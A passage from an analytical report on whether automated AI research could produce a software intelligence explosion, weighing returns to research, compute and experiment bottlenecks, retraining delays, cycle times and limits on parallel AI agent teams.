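The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to the estimates they list, assuming that research effort triples each year.

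| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining in general | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold is about 7%, and the 9% figure would mean acceleration is already self-sustaining. If the productivity gain were twofold instead of fourfold, AI would still fall short of the threshold. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that AI has crossed the threshold, although most combinations of plausible inputs put AI below it.

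The estimates disagree partly because some cover only pretraining and leave out gains from later stages of training. The data are also poor, because since 2024 outsiders have had only uncertain figures for the compute used to train leading models. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so errors in the compute figures lead to errors in their estimates.

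### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

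Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks that can't easily substitute for one another. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does on the tasks it can do, per unit of inference compute. Both have to improve quickly enough for AI research to keep accelerating by itself, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

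If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

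Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that AI of a given quality becomes about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year, excluding savings from better hardware, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The estimate for capability uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. Slightly under half of the growth in time horizons comes from better software, and counting only that part gives an r of 3.45.

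This suggests that the cost of running AI researchers is more likely to prevent an explosion than a lack of ability. But the capability figure is the weaker of the two, because it treats 96 test tasks as representative of AI research. Models may become able to handle longer tasks and still be unable to do work such as choosing a research direction.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli chose the inputs to span the published evidence, and stresses that the 49% is therefore not a probability. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing efficiency's true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. One estimate of that rate, based on the prices of models with downloadable weights, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which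 counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, is about 9% a year.

Tadepalli's model also changes what it takes to end the transition period. Forethought considers what happens once AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does quite all of it, but acceleration can still sustain itself if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. This condition is about long-run growth, so we can't infer from it when growth will start to speed up. The model leaves out experiment compute, which could be a major obstacle.

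### The length of the development cycle

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results from it. It expresses the balance between research gains and rising difficulty as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Once this number passes 1, small gains build on each other. If AI does all the research in the Jones equation, the reproduction number is r. In practice, an AI system's ideas count only if they get through testing and into the next model.

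The delay limits how fast the gains can build. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small lead can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, no matter how much research is done within each cycle. The lead grows even more slowly near the threshold, so a laboratory could cross it without noticing. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number.

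In the paper's simulations, the results depend heavily on the strength of the feedback. Each simulation has a six-month delay and starts from a baseline in which AI reaches broad human-level competence in 24 years. The last column gives the time from human-level competence to a much higher, superhuman level.

| Highest reproduction number | Years to human level | Further years to superhuman level |
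|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The inputs are illustrative, so the dates aren't forecasts, and the pattern is more informative. Stronger feedback shortens the wait for human-level AI about fivefold, but shortens the period after it 160-fold. There is no abrupt change at the threshold, and even feedback with a reproduction number of 0.2 saves about 22 years overall.

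Self-sustaining acceleration can also end. In the case where the reproduction number peaks at 1.06, it falls back below 1 well before AI reaches human level, because the remaining improvements are too hard to find. The progress made by then isn't lost, and a new approach to AI could push the number above 1 again.

Laboratories can also cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone, because an improvement at one speeds up research at the others. In one simulation, three such laboratories share their advances freely and go from human-level to superhuman AI in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that share less take 6.1 years, despite putting in more research effort. A calculation for a single company, such as the 9% figure for Anthropic, could therefore fall short of the threshold after the field had passed it.

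## How much does a limited supply of computing power slow it down?

The Jones equation doesn't distinguish researchers from the computing power they need to test their ideas. Better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on its existing chips, but it doesn't supply more chips for their experiments.

### Why ideas need experiments

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they usually train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. If the change helps, they try it on larger models, which takes much more computing power. Many ideas fail at this stage. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas help only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been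 a waste of effort with GPT-2, but it matters a great deal for recent models, and researchers needed large models to find that out.

Anthropic attributes most large-scale research progress to tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how soon it gets the results.

Published estimates of how laboratories divide their compute disagree. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on a report by the news site The Information, which found that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute that year for every three on training. The first estimate implies that experiments got nine times as much compute as training, and the second implies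 that they got a third as much. Part of the gap may come from differences in what counts as training, since laboratories also train models they never release.

Better figures may be coming, because Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to track three things, including how compute is divided. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026. Regular figures could show whether AI systems doing research are competing with experiments for chips, which one week's figure can't.

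### How researchers and compute combine

Economists describe how inputs combine with formulas called production functions. The Cobb-Douglas function is one of the simplest:

research effort = K^w · L^(1−w)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour from people and AI systems, and w is the weight on compute, a number between 0 and 1. The weights are elasticities, so if w is 0.5, 1% more labour raises research effort by about 0.5%. With compute fixed, extra labour always helps, but at this value of w a hundredfold increase speeds up research only tenfold.

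The CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", allows for a stricter limit:

research effort = [w · K^ρ + (1−w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. Fixed compute then caps research effort, however much labour the laboratory adds.

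Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies both formulas to AI research with equal weights. The table shows how many times faster research would go if compute stayed fixed and researchers didn't duplicate each other's work.

| Research labour | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.2 | CES, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
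| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

The ceiling of 32 comes from the compute term. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, but the compute term stays at 0.5, and 0.5 to the power of −5 is 32. The earlier growth-spurt example, in which AI made half of the training process free but only doubled overall efficiency, follows the same formula with ρ = −1.

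Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with AI researchers that supply roughly 900 times as much labour as the people they replace. That much labour gives a 30-fold speed-up under a Cobb-Douglas production function and a tenfold speed-up under a CES function with ρ = −0.2. Their median initial speed-up was eightfold, which already allows for a substantial shortage of compute.

Limited compute also raises the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights on compute and researchers, doubling the number of AI researchers with compute fixed raises research effort by only 41%, so the returns to research, r, have to be above 2 instead of 1. In general, r × (1−w) has to be above 1, where w is the weight on compute.

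With ρ = −0.2, the requirement gets harder to meet as labour grows. At today's level of labour, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort. Once labour has grown a thousandfold, 1% more adds only 0.2%, and r would have to be above 5. Eventually research effort almost stops growing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

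### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in AI by studying how laboratories' purchases changed with prices. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, including staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute.

Over this period compute became far cheaper relative to wages. A laboratory that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response as the percentage rise in compute per employee when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the CES function σ equals 1/(1−ρ), so a ρ of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.83.

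When Whitfill and Wu measured compute directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. They then estimated it at −0.10 by measuring compute in near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to a laboratory's largest training runs. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

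An invented example shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and the largest training runs become four times as big, so an experiment at that scale costs twice as much. If the laboratory keeps its staff and buys four times as much compute, it can run exactly as many large experiments as before.

When the price of raw compute fell, the laboratory bought so much more that its total bill doubled. We would expect this if compute could replace staff. But if we count experiments instead, the laboratory paid twice as much for the same number, which we would expect if its staff could do little without experiments.

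The estimate based on raw compute has better data behind it, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. For the estimate based on experiments, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, and therefore that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They leave open which estimate is right, and warn that the data are unreliable and cover only four companies. Neither estimate allows for researchers becoming more skilled or thinking faster, which is much of what AI might contribute.

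### Returns to research after allowing for compute

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, above the threshold of 1, but they found that a shortage of compute could push r below it. They used a Cobb-Douglas function and based the weight on compute on laboratories' budgets, since in a competitive market an input's share of spending should match its elasticity. They guessed that about two-thirds of spending on compute and researchers goes to compute, which leaves a weight of one-third on labour. Multiplying their estimates of r by one-third gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

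This result depends heavily on the weight given to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses 0.45. The table below applies both weights to Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, which show compute growing about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022. A result above 1 means that acceleration would sustain itself.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute weight 0.45 | Compute weight 0.67 |
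|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Both columns would be above 1 at fiftyfold and well below 1 at twofold. So even if we knew the weight on compute, the uncertainty about algorithmic progress would be large enough to change the answer.

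A laboratory could find out which weight is closer to the truth by cutting its experiment compute to a tenth. Research would slow down nearly fivefold if the weight is 0.67 and slightly less than threefold if it is 0.45. Ho and Whitfill propose a similar experiment, in which a laboratory gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares how much they achieve. They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and how much progress comes from better data. The main obstacle is cost, because a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as training a frontier model.

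In reaching their estimate of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden had already cut r from 4 to 1.7 because experiment compute and the scale of hardware would stop growing. Multiplying 1.2 by one-third as well would count much of the same shortage twice.

### Could researchers get more from the same compute?

Davidson doubts that compute is such a tight constraint, partly because he questions the evidence for a low ρ. Epoch researchers had used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing plants. Economists often estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour a thousandfold or more. Most estimates also cover only short periods. Over longer periods ρ tends to be closer to 0, perhaps because businesses find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research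 in days or weeks.

Davidson also finds the implications of a low ρ hard to believe. If ρ is −0.4, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software progress more than about six times faster than it is today. Davidson considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. They could design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the code, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options.

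Labour can also improve in quality. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. That gain alone would reach the ceiling implied by a ρ of −0.4. But none of the researchers has seen such situations, so their guesses are much better evidence that insiders doubt a low ceiling than that no such ceiling exists.

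Another reply is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train twice as many models of a given quality. The supply of AI researchers and the supply of experiments then grow together. If both doubled with every doubling of efficiency, the threshold for r would return to 1, whether or not labour and compute were complements.

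This works only if experiments of a fixed quality stay useful. If researchers need experiments close to the frontier, Whitfill and Wu explain, better algorithms don't let them run more, because an efficiency gain makes the largest training run and the experiments more powerful in equal proportion.

Davidson answers that the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. Yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of near-frontier experiments strictly limits progress. The shortage could still slow progress somewhat, since the number of researchers grew enormously over the same years and may have made up for it.

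The CES calculation also assumes that labour and compute are about equally scarce today, because it sets both to 1 and gives them equal weights. If we applied the same formula to a laboratory with today's chips and one slow researcher, ρ = −0.4 would imply that no amount of extra labour could make progress more than about six times faster. Real laboratories are surely far more than six times faster than that laboratory would be. For the ceiling to be that low from today's position, the present number, speed and skill of researchers would have to be close to the point where more labour stops helping, which would be quite a coincidence.

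History poses a similar problem for the formula. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown perhaps a hundred-million-fold, while research labour has grown only a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If compute and labour were strong complements, laboratories should by now be so short of labour that more chips would hardly help. But researchers keep asking for more compute, and laboratories keep paying very high salaries for talent, so neither input seems to have become a hard limit. This objection is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, because their number hasn't grown the way compute has.

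Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute probably wouldn't prevent an explosion from starting, but could stop it after gains of a few hundredfold or thousandfold. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, gives roughly 15% for a similar amount of software progress in a year. They therefore disagree more about the theory than about how likely this extreme outcome is.

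### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

A shortage of training compute could slow software progress even if laboratories could run all the experiments they wanted. Some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

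Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect in a study that Epoch AI describes, comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At that rate, its advantage grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

Their results, extended to 10^23 operations, imply that the innovations they studied raised efficiency more than 20,000-fold in total. Most of that gain came from switching to transformers and from better balancing model size with the amount of training data. The other innovations contributed very little.

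Improvements that yield larger gains at larger scales could seriously distort estimates of r, the returns to research. A laboratory that discovers one such improvement and then trains ever larger models will record rising efficiency for years without discovering anything else. If economists credit the whole rise to research effort, they will overestimate r. The gains that came from scale would end once compute stopped growing, however many AI researchers the laboratory had.

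The evidence has large gaps, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 operations, so their result for 10^23 is an extrapolation to 100,000 times as many. They didn't test improvements in the later stages of training. Their results also imply an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold a year, much less than Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, so something else probably accounts for a large share of progress.

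Better data is the leading candidate for progress that doesn't require more training compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published model-building recipes and public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the study could have missed much of the benefit of model improvements that work best at larger scales. Even so, the gains from data were large in runs that were tiny by current standards, which suggests that some kinds of progress don't have to wait for more compute.

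Davidson accepts that scale-dependent innovations make an explosion less likely, but argues that the effect is small if laboratories measure progress the way he suspects they do. In his example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency appears to have risen about 3.3-fold.

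To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should run the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the amount it used in 2025. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. The error stays modest because the comparison is always with the previous year's algorithms, so the baseline already includes any benefit that an older innovation gains from larger scale. A comparison with the LSTM would count that benefit again every year.

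These numbers are invented, but they show that a small error could still matter. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold reduces the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, and r falls by the same proportion. An r of 1.2 would fall below the threshold, to about 0.9, while an r of 3 would remain far above it. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements needed for this correction, which outsiders can't take themselves.

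### Recent progress with modest training runs

Recent evidence from Anthropic makes it harder to attribute most progress to larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan can see data that outside researchers have to estimate. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

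Epoch AI had similarly noticed earlier in the year that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If that pattern holds, a halt in the growth of training runs would slow progress less than Gundlach and colleagues' results imply.

However, small final training runs don't show that laboratories could do their research with little compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but a growing number of experiments may have produced many of the algorithms that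 kept the final runs small.

Nobody has seen how fast algorithms improve at a frontier laboratory whose compute has stopped growing. A partial test may come within a few years. Epoch AI expects that compute growth at the top laboratories could slow as they take up more of the world's supply. If algorithmic progress slowed too, despite more capable AI researchers, that would be strong evidence that experiments are the bottleneck. If progress continued at the same pace, the higher estimates of r would look much more credible.

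## How much time does research need, however many AIs do it?

A laboratory with all the chips it wanted would still have to wait for results. Training a model takes a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so extra chips can't run step 1,000 before step 999. How much AI can speed up the improvement cycle depends on how much of the cycle is spent on this kind of waiting.

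### Where the time goes in one cycle

| Step | What happens | What faster thinking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researchers study earlier results and choose something to try | Nearly all of the time shrinks |
| Code | They write the change and fix its errors | Most of the time shrinks, though the program still has to run |
| Small test | They train small models with and without the change | Setting up the test and reading the results get quicker, but the runs don't |
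| Large test | They repeat the comparison with bigger models | As for the small test, but with much longer runs |
| Training | The laboratory trains the new model | Very little, unless researchers find a way to shorten the run |
| Evaluation | Staff test what the model can do and whether it is safe | Analysis gets quicker, but long test tasks still take time |

Small tests can be very short. In an experiment from *AutoScientists* (2026), AI agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, and each run took five minutes on one chip. A person who needs an hour to think between such runs spends most of the day thinking, so a faster thinker could complete many more runs. The main training run of a frontier model takes about three months by Forethought's estimate, and almost all of that time is spent waiting.

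Suppose a research cycle takes 90 days, half spent thinking and half waiting for runs. If AI thinks 100 times as fast, the 45 days of thinking shrink to about 11 hours, but the waiting still takes 45 days, so the laboratory completes about twice as many cycles a year. Thinking a million times as fast would barely raise that number. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it can also end a growth spurt in model training.

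Twice as many cycles could still bring more than twice the progress. During a run, fast AI researchers could find many more improvements for the next model, so each cycle might bring a larger gain. They could also choose their experiments better. If that let them skip half of the runs, the wait would fall to about 23 days and the laboratory would complete nearly four times as many cycles as before. The wait would matter more if, as some researchers argue, models gain deep skills only when a laboratory trains a new version.

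### Would retraining block an acceleration?

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration in AI progress without stopping it. Retraining might seem to set a stricter limit, because if every new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, progress could never get much faster than that.

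Davidson starts from a model without retraining, in which software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, as in the earlier example with an r of 1.5. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable AI with half as many operations on the same chips. The pace of the whole cycle therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the earlier example, ten doublings would take about 38 months instead of 35.

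Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. The calculation also assumes that halving the operations in a training run halves the time it takes. If a run with half the operations still needed nearly as many steps in sequence, the delay would be much longer.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gives a bigger delay. It starts when an AI system that can do all AI research has just finished training, and software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability in the model becomes infinite. Real progress would reach some limit first, so the comparison between the columns is more useful than the totals.

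| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day run, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. The main reason is that training still takes 100 days even after research has sped up tenfold, whereas in the six-doublings calculation the laboratory shortens its runs throughout. The version with retraining also gives half its computing power to training, while the other gives all of it to research, which may explain some of the gap. In the spreadsheet, the laboratory keeps adding training to the same AI system, so the figures don't fully cover the case where it has to train a new one from scratch.

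Which estimate is more realistic depends on how suddenly full automation arrives. A laboratory whose research speeds up over several years has time, and a good reason, to shorten its training runs. A long transition would therefore leave less delay once research is fully automated.

Improvements made after the main training run are another way to avoid the delay. Better tools, prompts and fine-tuning can take effect without a new model, and so can techniques that make an existing model cheaper to run. All of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from improvements of this kind. Davidson leaves such gains out of the retraining estimates and accepts that they could allow very fast progress. But it is unclear how large they can get before the laboratory needs a better model. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays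 the same.

### What if cycles can get only so short?

Ord calls the time needed to go once around a feedback loop its *generation time*. It ranges from seconds for the tools around a model to months for pretraining and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Jones equation has no generation time because, in it, each improvement contributes to further research immediately.

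Capability can become infinite in finite time only if the cycles of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. A minimum cycle time makes this impossible, however large the gains are. If every cycle takes at least a minute, for example, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times could shrink towards zero.

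This still leaves room for accelerating and very fast growth. Suppose every cycle makes AI 20% more capable, and the cycle shrinks from 90 days to a minimum of 45. Capability goes from growing about 2.1-fold a year to growing about 4.4-fold a year. Growth accelerates while the cycles get shorter, then continues at the higher rate until AI nears some other limit. Ord considers this sequence plausible. If the gain per cycle also rose, growth would keep accelerating even after cycles stopped getting shorter. Steady growth can also be extremely fast. AI research that ran ten times as fast as before would bring a decade of progress every year.

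Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would help show how much shorter the cycles could get.

### How far can research be divided?

A laboratory that can't shorten its cycles could try more ideas in each one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is always a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at the same time.

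Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles everything in a factory can make at least twice as many goods. But if two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is almost worthless. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

The Jones equation allows for some duplication of research through its exponent λ, but it sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress about 4,000 times faster. Software that used to double in six months would double in just over an hour, less time than many single experiments take. Trammell makes the same point with a factory that builds robots. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have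 to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Trammell calls the missing input *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever lets people or machines divide research, work on the parts in parallel, coordinate the work and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. The software Anthropic has developed to coordinate teams of AI agents would also count. In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

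One source of the limit is *serial depth*, the number of steps that must happen in order. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods make a single experiment finish sooner. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems can be solved only by longer sequences of computation. It criticises the common practice of reporting compute as a single number, which doesn't distinguish many short calculations from one long one.

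AIs can't avoid the time research takes by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Trammell calculates that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

*Coordination* is the other source. A million AI researchers each need something useful to do, and they have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Finding ways to coordinate more of them is itself a research problem, with its own experiments and delays.

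### Three possible outcomes

Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, there is no delay. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

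A simplified calculation, which is not Trammell's own, illustrates the differences. It assumes that the amount of research effort a laboratory can use at once grows in proportion to A^p, where A is algorithmic efficiency. When this limit is lower than the supply of AI researchers, it replaces research effort in the Jones equation, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λp−β). In the table, λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and efficiency first doubles in six months, as in the earlier example. The limit applies from the start in the last two rows.

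| Outcome | p | λp−β | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 or more | 0.2 | 35 months |
| Slower explosion | 0.8 | 0.08 | 47 months |
| Steady growth | 0.67 | 0 | 60 months |

With p below two-thirds, growth would slow down. All three rows have the same r of 1.5, so an r above 1 no longer guarantees that progress will accelerate, though an r below 1 still rules out an explosion. Trammell thinks that researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them. If so, we can learn little from past data on human research about how fast the limit rises.

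Trammell also gives several reasons why AI researchers might be less constrained than people. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. AI systems presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Their individual judgement could also improve, which would speed up research without adding more of them.

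Lack of variety is currently a weakness of AI teams, because copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can alter an artificial network far more easily than a brain, so AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.

The size of the one-time jump could matter more than Trammell's three cases do. Suppose a laboratory could coordinate a thousand times as many AI researchers as it had on the first day of full automation, and their number doubled whenever efficiency did. It would reach the limit after about ten doublings, when efficiency had already risen a thousandfold. This limit would end the explosion early or slow its later stages, but it wouldn't delay the start.

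### What happens when teams of agents get bigger?

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones start to repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Several experiments in 2026 have tested parts of this proposal.

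*Agensh* (2026) comes closest in scale. It gave between 1 and 1,024 agents six hours to reproduce existing software, with the underlying model unchanged. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents' version passed 51%, and 1,024 agents' version passed 55%. Each doubling up to 128 agents added about 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added about 1.4. A team of 128 had also passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while a team of 8 needed 90 minutes, so 16 times as many agents were about three times as fast. Adding agents still helped up to 1,024, but the task had a known answer and a large set of tests, which makes it easier to divide than most research.

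*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents, in which the result depends on the logarithm of the time available multiplied by the logarithm of the number of agents. If we ignore the fitted constants, a laboratory that cuts the time enough to halve the first logarithm has to double the second to get the same result, which means going from 100 agents to about 10,000. The formula also assumes that enough agents would reach a perfect score in any amount of time, so it can't be used to test whether Trammell's limit exists. It does suggest that the number of agents needed rises very quickly as the time is cut.

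Results on training small language models, the kind of problem Trammell suggests, are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did no better than one at improving nanochat, a small model similar to NanoGPT. On a programming-contest problem they did 21% better than one, but most of that gain came early, and their score rose by only 1.2% in the second half of the run. Letting agents communicate didn't stop them from stalling. Making them restart without their working history helped on at least one task, which suggests that they had become stuck on their earlier ideas.

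*AutoScientists* had more success with nanochat. Its agents formed separate teams for the model's design, the training schedule and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and the paper attributes the gains to exploring these directions at the same time. The agents found seven improvements, in quite different parts of the program. Dividing the problem this way may explain why parallel work helped, but four agents and three teams are too few to find a limit that might apply to millions of agents.

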